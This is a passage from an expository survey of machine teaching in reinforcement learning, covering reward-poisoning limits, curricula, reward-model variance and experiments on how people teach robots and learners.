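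Even with bounded rewards, a teacher can make any policy the best one by giving a reward of 1 for every target action and 0 for every other action. But *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that some target policies are impossible to force by changing bounded rewards alone if the attacker has to keep the changes small. For example, suppose the target action normally gives a reward of 0, another action gives 0.5, and rewards can't be negative. Lowering the other action's reward to 0 only produces a tie, so the attacker has to keep adding reward to the target action for as long as the learner trains.

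*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly when an attacker can teach a target policy with a total reward change that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The result covers MDPs whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, including tabular MDPs. The attacker must be able to make the target policy strictly best in every state it visits without changing the rewards for the target's own actions. Otherwise, the total change has to grow in proportion to the number of episodes, even against standard learners with no special defences. Zhang and colleagues' teacher can stop changing rewards at the end of the lesson because the learner stops learning then.

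### Other learners

The results also hold for SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but updates its table one step later. Zhang and colleagues show that this delay at most doubles the number of visits to a state.

Learners that generalise between states can need fewer examples. Least-squares policy iteration, for instance, estimates values as a weighted sum of features instead of storing them in a table. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) gives the algorithm's teaching dimension as the number of features.

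Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, let the teacher redesign a bounded reward function as the learner's policy changes. They proved that a learner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward reaches the target policy after order A rounds. A teacher who gave every target action the highest reward would finish in one round. In experiments with more realistic learners, on two navigation tasks where the original reward came only at the goal, the adaptive rewards sped up learning considerably, especially when the learners started with different poor policies.

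Those learners used a *policy-gradient* method, which changes the probabilities of actions directly instead of estimating their values. Zhang and colleagues left the teaching dimension of such methods open. Later work bounds how quickly these methods learn from particular rewards but doesn't determine the shortest possible lesson.

Without a teacher, softmax policy gradient learners can be extremely slow. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed MDPs in which the number of updates needed to converge is at least S raised to a power that grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), even if the learner can calculate every update exactly.

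A teacher can help just by changing when the learner gets a reward. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) studies a tree in which the learner turns left or right H times and only the leftmost path meets the cost limit for a reward. A random learner needs 2^H attempts on average to find that path. The teacher therefore starts with a looser limit, so that half of all paths earn a reward, and tightens it as the learner improves. This reduces the number of attempts to order H³. At a depth of 20, the paper's formula gives about 12,400 attempts to learn a policy that makes each turn correctly at least 90% of the time, while a random learner needs more than a million on average to find the path.

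A teacher who could reward each turn separately would do far better still. With a Q-learner that never explores, she would need at most 20 attempts, because she could reward a left turn or punish a right one and so settle at least one more turn on each attempt.

Tzannetos and colleagues also used their method to train a language model to answer school mathematics problems very briefly. Its answers shrank from about 140 tokens to 3, and its accuracy fell only from 77% to 74% on one of the computers they tested. Training with the strict length limit from the start reduced accuracy to 61%.

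A teacher whose rewards rank every answer correctly may still teach badly. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that a policy-gradient learner improves slowly if its likely answers all earn nearly the same reward. The time needed for a given improvement is at least of order v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the rewards under the starting policy. If two equally likely answers earn 0.50 and 0.51 instead of 0 and 1, the ranking is the same, but v is 10,000 times smaller and the bound is about 22 times larger.

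In one experiment, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters learned much more slowly from rewards that ranked its outputs perfectly but had low variance than from less accurate rewards with higher variance. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the inaccurate reward models worked better than the true reward. With longer training, however, inaccurate rewards stopped helping sooner and could make the model worse. The best rewards also depended on the model's starting policy, so a teacher can't choose them without knowing something about the learner.

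A teacher may even do better by withholding credit for a fairly good answer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that starts out much more likely to give a mediocre answer than the best one. Rewarding the mediocre answer makes it even more common, and the learner gets stuck on it for a long time. If p is the starting probability of the best answer, reaching that answer takes at least order p^(−14/13) time with the true rewards, but at most order 1/p if the mediocre answer earns the minimum reward. The difference can be arbitrarily large, but the ratio between these bounds grows slowly as p shrinks, and is about 2.9 at p = one in a million, ignoring constants.

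Shang and colleagues tested the idea by training a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When one was much easier for the model at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both reward schemes tended to work well.

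## Do people choose the examples that the theory recommends?

Most of the teachers so far have been ideal ones that can work out the best lesson. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) asked 31 ordinary people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photos of objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and labelled each one "graspable" or "not graspable". The task was then to teach a threshold on a line, for which the shortest lesson is the two objects closest to the boundary, one on each side. The participants held up one photo at a time and told the robot its label, using as few photos as they thought necessary. The researchers didn't tell them that the robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing.

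None of the participants started at or near the boundary. Twenty began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with some other object. The average lesson had about eight examples instead of two. Fourteen people began with one object of each kind, usually from opposite ends, and tended to work inwards. Another 14 mostly worked along the line in one direction, and three showed only graspable objects. Most participants said afterwards that they had wanted to start with clear examples.

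Khan and colleagues suggest that people expect a learner to consider many features. After seeing a spoon and a sofa, for example, a robot might think the difference is colour. In their model, each object has d features with values between 0 and 1, and the correct label depends on whether the first feature is above or below ½. The learner picks at random from all the single-feature thresholds that fit the examples. If it picks the wrong feature, its labels are right only half the time.

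Suppose the teacher's first two examples have the values a and 1 − a on the relevant feature. Moving them apart leaves more bad thresholds on that feature, but it also makes the learner more likely to pick that feature in the first place. If c is the total length of the intervals of thresholds that still fit on the irrelevant features, the expected error is smallest at

a = (1 + √(c² + 2c) − c)/2.

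With no irrelevant features, c is 0 and a is ½, which is the boundary lesson. With ten features, c is 3 on average and a is 0.94. Each further pair of examples rules out most of the remaining irrelevant features, so the best pairs move inwards. Using the average values of c, the formula gives values of a of about 0.82 for the second pair, 0.70 for the third and 0.61 for the fourth.

This explanation fits the people who worked inwards, but not the equally large group who went along the line. It also implies that people would start at the boundary if the objects differed in only one way, a prediction that Khan and colleagues left to future work.

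People also favour extremes when there is no boundary to teach, provided they can show two examples. *What Makes a Good Example?* (Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette, 2026) asked 24 adults to teach someone to recognise a species of imaginary creature whose members vary gradually between two extremes. When participants could show only one creature, they most often picked the one in the middle, in 26% of trials. When they could show two, they most often picked both extremes. Showing both extremes works well for a learner that assumes the smallest range that fits the examples, just as two opposite corners are enough to teach a box when larger boxes come first.

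### Can instructions make people better teachers?

In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) had people teach conjunctions to a virtual robot. Each conjunction defined a type of cartoon face, and the faces had 8 or 16 two-valued features. A face is angry, for example, if its brows are raised at the outer ends and its mouth turns down, whatever its other features. The shortest lesson for this concept has four examples.

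Half of the 160 participants received only a promise of extra pay for the best teacher. The other half received the optimal procedure in everyday language: show an angry face, show another with every irrelevant feature reversed, and then change one relevant feature at a time to make faces that aren't angry. After as many examples as the shortest lesson contains, the robot classified an average of 82% of faces correctly when its teacher had these instructions and 39% when its teacher didn't. The robot said "not sure" unless all the remaining conjunctions agreed, so it never gave a wrong answer.

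Cakmak and Lopes ran a similar test with 80 people and the navigation tasks they had used for their algorithm. Participants chose only where a demonstration started, and the program drew the optimal route from the square they clicked. Half were also told that a route is informative if it shows every type of terrain and starts where the alternatives are nearly as good.

| Task and result | Without instructions | With instructions |
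|---|---|---|
| Faces, examples identify the concept | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| Faces, shortest possible lesson | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
| Navigation, optimal demonstrations | 5 of 40 | 17 of 40 |

In both experiments, most people still fell short of the best lesson. In one navigation task, crossing dark ground used ten times as much battery power as crossing light ground. People's demonstrations failed to rule out an average of 54% of the possible reward weights without instructions and 30% with them, compared with 0.06% for the algorithm's demonstration. The reduction with instructions was statistically significant only in this task, out of four. Common mistakes were assuming that the longest route was the most informative and starting too close to the goal.

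For the faces, people struggled with the negative examples because they forgot what the original face looked like or which features they had already changed. Of the 80 people with instructions, 57 reported no problems, although only 17 followed the instructions perfectly. Cakmak and Thomaz therefore propose an equally short lesson in which the teacher gives only the two positive examples and the robot then asks about one feature at a time.

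Without instructions, many people changed the features one by one, even the irrelevant ones. This is inefficient for the robot, but a human pupil might not keep track of a dozen changes at once. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that people taught as if the robot learned the way humans do.

Vaguer advice, to vary the positive examples and make the negative ones near misses, also helped with the faces, but less than the step-by-step procedure. In another test, 40 people taught a program to tell polar bears from other animals by choosing from 50 photos. People given this advice chose animals in the snow more often than people without it, and their programs were more accurate after five examples. By the end, both groups' programs were nearly perfect.

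Practice, like instructions, can help people teach better. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), guiding and training people with a measure of demonstration quality reduced the error in a simple robot's learned skill by up to 66.5%. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) found that training novices improved the accuracy of the robot's skill by 79% on average, and by 64% for skills the novices had not practised. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, the improvements were 89% and 70%, with only eight demonstrations per lesson.

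### Showing a task and doing it

These experiments compared people with an optimal teacher. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Mark Ho and colleagues instead compared how people act when they are trying to teach and when they are simply performing the same task. The paper includes a model of a teacher who considers what an observer will infer.

The model has three steps. Someone who is only doing the task chooses better actions more often, which gives each route j a probability P_doing(j | R) under the reward function R. An observer who assumes this behaviour uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function:

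P_observing(R | j) ∝ P_doing(j | R) P(R).

A teacher then favours routes that lead this observer to the right answer:

P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α.

At α = 0 the teacher picks a route at random, and as α grows she settles on the most informative one.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give an example in which a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. Suppose that a person who isn't trying to teach walks on the grass half the time if it is allowed, and otherwise always takes the pavement. If the robot considers both possibilities equally likely at first, seeing her on the grass makes it certain that grass is allowed, while seeing her on the pavement lowers the probability to 1/3. When grass is allowed, a teacher with α = 1 chooses between grass and pavement in proportion to these probabilities, 1 and 1/3, so she walks on the grass three quarters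 of the time. With α = 2, she does so 90% of the time.

The first experiment in *Showing versus Doing* used a grid with three possible goals, and the analysis covered 59 people. Some had to reach a goal, and others had to show a partner which goal was the right one. Two of the goals could be reached by a route that distinguished them more clearly from the others. People who were showing took that route in 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were doing, even though arriving at a goal was enough to identify it. People who were showing also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

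In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan could each be either safe or lose them two points. People doing the task took efficient routes. Those demonstrating it went out of their way to cross several safe colours, and some went back and forth between them. On average, they returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people doing the task. They earned just as many points because safe tiles carried no penalty, so we can't tell from this experiment how much people would give up to teach well.

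The researchers then gave both sets of routes to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that people are only doing the task. It learned the true rewards better from showing than from doing. However, the researchers had ruled out positive rewards for coloured tiles. Without this restriction, an algorithm that assumes nearly optimal behaviour could infer from someone's back-and-forth walk on orange tiles that orange earns points. A learner that enforces every constraint behind a behavioural equivalence class would be especially prone to this error, since an optimal expert would not delay reaching the goal unless the delay earned a reward.

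### People who teach with rewards

Chuang and colleagues recruited 791 people to train the simulated dogs that have to get home from any of four tiles. Each person trained three dogs by rating every move on a scale from −1 to 1, with at most 40 steps per dog. The dogs were Q-learners of several kinds, but participants didn't know which kind they had. An optimal teacher always succeeds, taking 11 steps on average whichever kind the dog is.

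The results below are for people who could preview how a rating would change the dog's preferences.

| Learner | Dogs taught successfully | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0 | 51% | 20.9 |
| Discount factor 0.1 | 47% | 21.3 |
| Discount factor 0.45 | 37% | 21.5 |
| Discount factor 0.9 | 22% | 22.0 |
| Ignores the future, averages all past ratings | 27% | 21.8 |

People did best with a dog that cared only about the latest rating. A dog that takes the future into account may still like a move the teacher has just punished, because of where the move leads. Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect a learner to respond predictably and at once. The evidence that people prefer fast learners is weaker, because all four ordinary Q-learners had the same high learning rate of 0.9. It rests mainly on the last row, where each new rating counts for less than the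 one before. The preview slightly reduced the number of steps but did not significantly raise the success rate.

The comparison with the optimal teacher is somewhat unfair to people. The researchers excluded 203 of the 2,247 dogs because they had learned in fewer steps than the optimal teacher's average, but kept the optimal teacher's own lucky runs in that average. People still failed with about half of the easiest dogs. The limit on ratings probably wasn't the problem there, since a single full punishment or reward was enough to make any move's entry clearly negative or positive. To do well, a teacher has to start by leading the dog away from home, which looks wrong at first.

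### People who learn from chosen examples

Narayan reversed the roles and had a program use chosen demonstrations to teach 39 people the policies of a simulated taxi and a robot that can ride a skateboard. Between demonstrations, participants predicted the robot's route in a new layout. One group only gave a route, a second also explained it, and a third first had to find and correct the mistake in a wrong route.

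The wrong routes came from common mistakes in earlier studies. For example, many people had sent the taxi through mud because they thought mud cost less than two ordinary moves. Everyone took a test immediately afterwards, and 30 people returned one to one and a half days later for a second test.

The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The two groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the tests and the control group got slightly worse, but the differences were not statistically significant. With only 8 to 12 people per group in the second test, the study could have missed a real benefit. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

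The program chose its demonstrations for learners who work out the rewards from them, as in IRL. Of the 25 people whose explanations Narayan classified, 15 mostly reasoned this way, for instance by weighing a detour against what it would earn. The others mostly copied what they had seen, restated the goal or said how confident they felt, so a lesson designed for an IRL learner may not suit them. People who reasoned like IRL learners also made better predictions, but the study doesn't show whether the reasoning caused this or whether stronger participants were more likely to reason that way.

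### Should a learner assume that it has a teacher?

A learner that expects an optimal teacher would misunderstand most of the people who taught the robot about graspable objects. In the class of thresholds on the whole numbers from 1 to 10, starting with the most graspable object corresponds to showing that 10 is positive. Under the subset teaching dimension, where each side assumes that the other behaves optimally, that example means that *only* 10 is positive. If the teacher then shows that 1 is negative, the learner can't reconcile the two examples, because the second belongs to the lesson for a different threshold. A learner that only checks for consistency can use both, because it keeps every threshold that fits and narrows the range as the teacher moves inwards.

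But a learner that ignores the teacher's intentions wastes information. Suppose the robot sees someone take the pavement on two walks. The odds that grass is forbidden are 4 to 1 if she is only walking somewhere, but 16 to 1 if she is teaching with α = 1, because a teacher would probably have used the grass if it were allowed. A robot that wrongly assumes she isn't teaching needs four walks to reach 16 to 1. The opposite mistake makes the robot far too confident that grass is forbidden, since a person who isn't teaching takes the pavement on both walks a quarter of the time even when grass is allowed.

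Milli and Dragan proved that one of these mismatches never ends better than the other. They call a person who only does the task *literal* and one who teaches *pedagogic*, and they use the same words for robots that expect each kind of person. When person and robot share the same payoff, the four pairings rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic person, pedagogic robot
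2. pedagogic person, literal robot
3. literal person, literal robot
4. literal person, pedagogic robot

In the proof, each robot responds as well as possible to the person it expects, so the first pairing is at least as good as the second, and the third at least as good as the fourth. A pedagogic person chooses her behaviour to help a literal robot, so the second pairing is at least as good as the third.

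This ranking of final payoffs doesn't settle which assumption a robot should make, because it doesn't measure how much the robot loses when its assumption is wrong. If the four payoffs were 100, 60, 50 and 49, for example, a literal robot would lose 40 points with a pedagogic person, while a pedagogic robot would lose one point with a literal person. The pedagogic robot would then be the better choice even if only one person in ten was trying to teach.

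Milli and Dragan therefore also tested both robots on the routes that people had taken across the coloured tiles. When people were only doing the task, the literal robot inferred the rewards more accurately, as expected. When people were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot should have been more accurate, but it did slightly worse, though the difference wasn't significant. It did do better than the literal robot when simulated teachers followed the model exactly.

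Real teachers evidently differed from the model. Only 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. When the simulation included this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. The pedagogic robot was still ahead in this simulation, so people must also have differed from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a mixed model that fitted people's behaviour much better didn't help, because a model that predicts routes better can be worse for inferring the rewards behind them.

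Some evidence also favours having learners assume that a teacher chose their examples. According to *Pedagogical learning*, cognitive science research has found that the examples people choose for teaching work best when learners know that a teacher chose them. Brown and Niekum's ball-sorting learner also benefited from this assumption. But the benefit depends on the teacher behaving as the learner expects. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of systems that learn from people's corrections to images, warns that a mismatch can remove it.

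Milli and Dragan suggest helping people teach literal robots instead of building robots that assume people are teaching well. The standard IRL algorithm in *Showing versus Doing* benefited from people's efforts to teach even though it didn't account for them, and the experiments with faces and navigation suggest that a few sentences of instruction can make those efforts more effective.
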